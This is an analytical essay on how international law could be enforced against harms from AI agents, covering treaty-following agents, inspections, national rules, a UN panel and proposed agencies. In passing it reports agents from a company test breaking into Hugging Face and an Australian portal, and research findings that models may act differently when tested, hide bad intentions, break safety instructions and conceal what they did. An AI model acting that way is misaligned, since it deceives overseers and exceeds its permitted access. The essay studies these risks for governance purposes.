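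Legal skill is probably not the main obstacle. Judges in the 2025 Jessup competition, a student mock trial in international law, unknowingly gave AI-written submissions average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis less impressive than the organisation. A more worrying experiment by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law without having used it. They had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits. Agents representing a government and the other party to a dispute could similarly produce respectable arguments for whatever each side wanted.

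#### How could the other side check?

Each party could publish its agents' instructions and let the other party test the agents on difficult cases. If the answers were consistently acceptable, the parties might not need to know exactly how the agents reached them. People already decide whether to trust judges partly by observing whether they treat similar cases alike.

The comparison with judges has limits. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and researchers have found that training a model not to express bad intentions can teach it to hide them. A model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the agent they tested was the one the government used afterwards.

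Even if an agent followed treaties perfectly, a government could still run a different one. An official whose agent refused to attack the power station could give the task to another department, a contractor or a human hacker. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises this loophole and raises the possibility of covering every agent that a state deploys, or every agent on its territory. The proposal could reduce the need for intrusive inspections of declared agents, but other states would still need to find undeclared ones, which is much harder than finding a large data centre.

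#### Why would a state agree?

A government might comply because it wants others to trust it. An AI agent that is loyal but ignores the law may break a treaty on its own initiative if it thinks its government will benefit. The other party cannot tell whether anyone ordered the breach and may assume the government did. A government that intends to keep its promises therefore has a reason to prove that its agents will not break them. It may also worry that agents will carry out orders that human officials would refuse or leak. In experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did.

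Treaty-following agents could also make promises between unequal states more credible. A country that leads in AI might offer to share the benefits of AI if others give up a race they cannot win. The others will fear that the leader will stop sharing once it is far enough ahead. If the leader's agents managed the sharing and would not obey an order to end it, the promise would be harder to break. This works only if the leader cannot replace the agents.

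A government preparing to break a treaty would not want its agents to refuse orders in a crisis, especially if it thought its rival had secretly kept agents that would obey. Treaty-following AI therefore suits states that are broadly willing to comply but distrust each other, or distrust their own officials and machines. It would do less to restrain a state that had already decided to cheat.

The proposal also needs new law. *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on new AI treaties and leaves to later work how to make agents follow existing international law. It mainly concerns agents run by states, while private companies ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal. States could agree to require the same behaviour from companies, or companies could adopt a common standard. A company that could not keep its agents inside a test environment would first have to show that it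 could make them follow a treaty.

### Would a large lead put a state beyond reach?

Varun Krovi said in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that superintelligent AI could "fundamentally alter global balances of power". A state with a large enough lead might design its own chips, defend its networks against any rival and grow rich without foreign customers. Chip controls, cyber countermeasures and market access would then lose much of their effect. If the state were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could already veto enforcement measures against itself.

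A country leading in AI would need time to become independent of other countries. It could not quickly replace ASML's machines or Taiwan's factories, even with excellent software. Its companies would still want foreign customers, and several of its rivals have nuclear weapons. Other governments would therefore have the most influence before the lead became large, while the leader still needed their equipment and markets. If they waited for a clear violation, penalties might no longer matter by then.

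The strategy paper that Krovi was promoting suggests that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance. Governments might do this, but it would not enforce existing law. Training a powerful model usually breaks no existing rule, so a state could seldom justify the sabotage as a countermeasure.

Another possibility is that the leading states would restrain themselves. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to join a ban and help enforce it. It adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody would win. But North Korea did build the weapons, despite sanctions that the Security Council first imposed in 2006 with the support of China and Russia. A state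 that expects to control superintelligent AI may likewise see it as too valuable to give up, and believe that taking it away would be too dangerous for other states.

Confidence in legal restraint was low in 2026. *International Law is dead, long live International (Climate Change) Law* (Sindico, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described a "rupture" of the global order, and that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could no longer rely on rules alone to defend its interests. Middle powers that share this view may be more willing to combine their markets and industries. They may also build their own advanced AI, which would increase the number of states that need to be restrained.

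### Who would restrain the enforcer?

An institution able to overcome resistance from the United States or China would need extraordinary powers. It might control permits for most of the world's advanced chips, hold detailed records of what data centres were doing, and have the authority to shut them down. Whoever gained control of it could disable a rival's economy or protect their own forbidden project. Governments might also use its monitoring against journalists and political opponents.

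Ordinary sanctions already show how an enforcer can make mistakes or abuse its power. The UN Security Council once had the assets of suspected al-Qaeda supporters frozen without giving them a proper chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's list, because they violated his rights. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several of its judges, whose job was to enforce international law.

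An AI enforcer would need similar protection against both kinds of abuse. Companies and states should be able to challenge an order before independent judges, although in an emergency the challenge might have to come after the shutdown. Each shutdown could expire after a few days unless the enforcer renewed it, and one group of officials could investigate a breach while another decided the penalty.

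Control over the chips could also be divided, for example by giving five governments each part of the key needed to disable a data centre. If all five had to agree, any of them could protect its own companies, so each would again have a veto. If three were enough, three allied governments could shut down the other two's data centres. The United States and China would probably accept only the unanimity rule, while smaller states without a part of the key would have reason to distrust both arrangements.

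## Can enforcement capacity be built without a new treaty?

A body able to shut down American and Chinese data centres would need a treaty that neither country is likely to sign. Most enforcement is less drastic, and a national parliament can, for example, let a regulator fine companies for hiding incidents without a treaty. Those who prefer enforcing existing international law to making new law have to show how much such powers can achieve, especially when the evidence is in another country.

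### Why inspectors need consent

In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a legal rule permits it. If British officials entered OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and copied an agent's logs without American permission, the United Kingdom would be breaking international law, even if its purpose was to enforce international law.

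The United States could invite inspectors in, but a government with something to hide would not. Consent is most useful when a government gives it before anyone knows what inspectors will find. Governments rarely give such consent unless their rivals accept the same inspections, and they normally put that kind of agreement in a treaty.

This objection is sound, but it concerns enforcement powers, whereas the argument for existing law is mainly about rules of conduct. A rule of conduct restricts what a state or company may do. An enforcement power lets officials look for breaches or respond to them. If the United States and China agreed to let each other's inspectors search AI laboratories for evidence of attacks on foreign power grids, the agreement would not prohibit anything new, because such attacks are already unlawful. It would still be a treaty, and probably as hard to negotiate as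 a new prohibition.

The slogan "enforcement, not new law" is therefore defensible as a claim that states need few new rules of conduct, but they cannot have foreign inspectors without making some law.

A binding written agreement between states counts as a treaty under international law, whatever the states call it. An American president can make many of these as "executive agreements", without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for treaties. Some agreements on access could therefore avoid that vote, though a later president could abandon them more easily.

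Even a ratified treaty may not give inspectors access. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but its 1998 implementing law requires a warrant if a company refuses entry and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would probably want similar exceptions for AI laboratories.

### Powers that investigators already have abroad

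Some older treaties already help with evidence. Australia and the United States both belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets one country ask another to preserve computer data before it is deleted. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point. If Services Australia had noticed the entry into its Medicare portal in June, Australian police could have tried to preserve OpenAI's logs this way. But the request must concern a criminal offence, and an intrusion that nobody intended may not be one.

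A newer agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2024, lets Australian authorities order American service providers to hand over data directly. They may not use it to target an American person or company. The agreement could help them pursue an Australian criminal who rented an agent from OpenAI, but they could not use it to obtain the records of OpenAI's own tests.

### What national law can do

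A state can regulate companies on its own territory without other states' permission. It can require them to report incidents by a deadline, keep logs and admit inspectors. Because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, those two governments could cover nearly all of them.

In June 2026, the United States showed that it can restrict AI models quickly under its existing export controls, without a treaty. As Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 30 June.

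Rasser objects that the United States resorts to blunt tools because it has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedy for the risks it finds. The order is also an imperfect precedent for enforcing international law, since it did not enforce an international rule and the foreign users who lost access had no say in it. A government with this much power over its companies can use it to protect other countries from them, but can just as easily use it for its own ends.

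The United States otherwise has little law on the safety of advanced models. Koonin (2026) reports that statutes in California and New York requiring transparency and safety measures from frontier developers took effect in 2026. Just Security reports that the administration has tried to override state laws and dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier AI, and that federal bills have stalled in committee. Not all companies oppose legislation. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

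On 29 September, six days after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare intrusion, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Under it, Australia would have had no public authority to ask for OpenAI's logs.

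National law also works better against companies than against governments. An American regulator could inspect OpenAI, but it is unlikely to expose an American intelligence agency that had used an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry. When a government is suspected of a breach, the victim needs evidence from someone that government does not control.

### Linking regulators without a treaty

In November 2024, nine governments and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose members have since tested models together. The founding members included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The institutes can agree on how to test an agent and warn each other about what they find. However, they cannot share records that their national laws do not let them obtain, and the British government set up its institute without the legal power to demand a model from a developer.

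Securities regulators have cooperated on enforcement without a treaty since 2002, exchanging evidence under a memorandum that is not legally binding. A regulator may sign only after showing that its national law lets it obtain the relevant records and share them with foreign regulators. Several countries changed their laws to qualify. More than 120 regulators have signed, and they make thousands of requests a year.

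AI regulators could copy this arrangement. Each would need the power to demand an AI agent's logs and share them with a foreign counterpart investigating an intrusion. The United States would have to pass a law before it could join, but other states would not have to ratify anything together, so the network could begin with the governments that were ready.

A network can also put pressure on governments that stay out. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989, publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are wary of dealing with countries on the list, so governments often change their laws to get off it. The system is weaker against powerful countries. In 2016 the task force's reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on company ownership transparency because it let people hide who owned companies, but the task force never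 put the country on the list.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports a distributed system for governing AI. He worries that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and wants to build independent expertise in many places. His model is the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and allocate addresses.

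The comparison with internet standards is less helpful on compliance. A network operator has a selfish reason to follow those standards, because a network that ignores them cannot connect to the others, but a laboratory that skips a safety test suffers no similar automatic loss. Someone would have to impose a penalty, as banks do for the Financial Action Task Force.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the most powerful models and could pause their development. The institutes would have real authority, but only because states had consented to it by treaty.

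### What the UN panel and dialogue have done

The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, but it can vote by majority to create bodies that study and discuss a problem. In August 2025 it created two for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses.

The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, from the science of AI to human rights and security. The Panel warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

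Five days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The meeting lasted two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to use the Panel's findings to guide it.

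The Panel's most useful work for enforcement so far is its brief on the attack on Hugging Face, released ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke in. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI's test had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could reliably control agents.

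The brief is not legally binding, but a victim state could still cite it as evidence of what a government should have known about the risks of careless testing.

However, the Panel cannot replace an investigator. It cannot question OpenAI's staff under oath or require the company to produce logs, and it cannot rule that the United States broke the law. It also has to keep governments' support without letting them shape its conclusions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke calls this balance fragile and warns that scientific bodies that lose it also lose their authority.

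### An order from the Security Council

Security Council resolution 1540, a 2004 order on weapons of mass destruction, is the best precedent for building enforcement capacity without a treaty. All fifteen members voted for it that April, a few months after investigators exposed a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Existing treaties mainly restrained states, and the Council wanted to stop terrorists and smugglers too.

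States must outlaw helping such groups make or acquire the weapons. They must also secure dangerous materials and control their export. The ban on helping arguably already covers a person who knowingly supplies an AI model to help a terrorist group make a biological weapon.

A Council committee collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with those that offer it. The committee has no inspectors who can enter a country without consent, and the resolution sets no automatic penalty. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but many still have gaps in their laws, often because they lack staff and money.

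A similar resolution on AI could require every state that hosts advanced developers to make them report serious incidents and preserve their agents' logs. It could also require those states to warn any country whose systems an agent had entered. This would still be new law, though not a treaty. India objected in 2004 that a body of fifteen states should not legislate for all the others, and that objection would be at least as strong for AI.

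The permanent members of the Security Council gave up little by adopting Resolution 1540 in 2004, because it was aimed at terrorists and smugglers. Rules for AI developers would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto them. A short resolution on reporting is more likely to pass than one on inspections, since both governments would benefit from hearing about a dangerous AI agent in the other's country.

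### Proposals for an AI agency

Only a treaty is likely to give international inspectors a lasting right to enter laboratories in many countries. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate start from the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower suggested the agency in December 1953, and its founding treaty took effect in July 1957. That was fairly quick, but joining the agency did not by itself oblige a state to admit inspectors. Most states accepted broad inspections only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

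States had a reason to join the International Atomic Energy Agency because it helped them use nuclear technology for medicine and electricity. It now has about 180 members and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, mostly from compulsory contributions. It can report a breach to the Security Council.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We, the Robots?* (2021). States would share the benefits of AI in return for a promise not to develop the most dangerous kinds. He thinks existing laws can deal with most uses of AI most of the time, but still sees a need for a new institution.

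Chesterman also recognises that the nuclear comparison fits poorly. Private companies developed modern AI, and software is much easier to copy and move than uranium. In a 2023 essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, he added that the states with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to supply the missing incentive. An international agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI and make them more alike. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to states without an approved set of rules. This might persuade a country that imports its chips to adopt such rules, but not the United States. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) acknowledges that controlling access to chips is contested because some countries already restrict exports.

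#### China's organisation

China is the only major power to have turned a proposal into an institution. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organisation is outside the UN system.

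Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organisation will promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish members. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. These could help governments that lack experts. Because those governments have no laboratories to inspect, the training may at first be more useful to them than a right of inspection.

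The legal scholar Jianyun Huang wants an organisation with much stronger powers. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), he argues that treaty authority is "indispensable to any credible enforcement regime". He would begin with a general convention and add binding protocols as states agreed on them. He also borrows from civil aviation, where a country must notify the aviation agency if it departs from an international standard. That rule created pressure to comply without sanctions, though airlines and governments also benefit directly when airports work in similar ways.

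#### Martin and Kelly's narrower treaty

A year before publishing their November 2026 model of auditable limits on frontier AI, Martin and Kelly (2025) proposed a binding treaty in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*. It would cover the conditions in which companies develop the most advanced models and leave other AI alone. Companies might have to work in secure laboratories, like those that handle deadly viruses, with no internet connection.

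The proposal goes beyond enforcing existing law, because no general rule now requires such laboratories. But its narrow scope would leave fewer interests to bargain over. It would start with only the leading AI states, much as the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

That precedent also shows how hard it can be to get states to consent to inspections. The three governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered two or three visits a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. An AI treaty could similarly cover whatever states can observe without entering each other's laboratories, but a secret test of an agent would leave little or nothing for other states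 to detect.

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Funding | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's organisation, as founded | Promotes cooperation and governance | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | No budget in Xinhua's account of the agreement | No hold over American developers |
| Huang's stronger version | Binding safety standards, monitoring and dispute settlement, for civilian AI only | Open to all states, with equal standing | Richer members would pay into a technology fund | The states it most needs to monitor could stay out |
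| Chesterman's agency | Oversees limits on dangerous AI and helps share its benefits | Potentially all states | Presumably members' contributions, as in the nuclear agency | Companies own the technology, which is easy to copy |
| Martin and Kelly's convention | Reporting and verification of how companies develop frontier models | Could start with the leading AI states | Left open in their 2025 outline | Verification would be far harder than for nuclear weapons |

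Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence have drafted more detailed plans for institutions. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes an agency with a conference of all members to set its budget, an executive council and a technical staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that restricts AI training. Both plans would need an inspectorate mainly to enforce limits that do not yet exist.

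### American opposition

The United States is the largest political obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. Martin and Kelly note that Trump's AI Action Plan also criticised the UN and similar bodies for burdensome rules.

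Some analysts defend this position on security grounds. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power. A government that believes this will not want to stop while a rival might continue in secret. There is some historical support for this reluctance, as *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

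Those arguments are strongest against limits on building AI. The United States would lose no military advantage by having to tell Australia that an agent had entered Australian computers, and it would want the same warning from China. American regulators also share evidence with foreign counterparts in finance, despite their government's dislike of global institutions. But any duty to open laboratories to foreign inspectors would raise the security objection again, because the inspectors might learn how the best models work.

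Other governments could start building enforcement capacity without the United States. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a call for compulsory testing and incident reporting, and for exploring a new institution to set standards and support verification. At launch, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and Komaitis counted more than 30 countries in October. Supporting governments could require tests for any model sold in their markets, but not for models that American companies kept for internal use.

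### Slow bargaining and a short budget

When an agreement requires consensus, any reluctant government can weaken it, as Russia did at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. Starting with a general convention and adding protocols later can reduce the problem, because governments do not have to settle everything at once. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a broad convention that also contains specific obligations where states already agree.

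How well this approach works depends on how soon states build on the first agreement. States agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. Martin and Kelly cite the 1992 climate convention and the Paris Agreement as a model, but those were 23 years apart. The first text could include incident reporting, since the Finnish and Norwegian call suggests that many governments already support it, but inspections would probably have to wait for a later one.

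The UN also has little money for new institutions. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and members owed it a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Such cuts make it hard to hire AI engineers, whom companies can pay far more.

A separate agency could be funded by a levy on AI developers instead of the UN's budget. If four developers each had annual revenue of $40 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $160 million a year. Governments would need to collect the levy and pass it on, so that companies could not punish the agency by withholding payment. States could also withhold money to punish an agency they fund, and the United States supplies about a quarter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget.

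### How quickly a crisis can produce a treaty

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chernobyl supports this and shows what governments may be willing to accept. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By 26 September, states had negotiated and adopted a convention requiring them to warn any country that a nuclear accident might affect. It came into force a month later.

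The convention set no limits on how states could run their reactors and provided no penalties. It let each government choose whether to warn others about accidents with nuclear weapons. Those omissions made agreement easier, but the Soviet Union still accepted a duty to report the kind of accident it had just tried to keep quiet.

Governments could adopt a similar convention for AI agents. It would be a new treaty, but far simpler than one that created an inspectorate. But a government could pass on only what it knew. The convention would have given Australia an earlier warning about Medicare only if American law had also required OpenAI to inform the US government.
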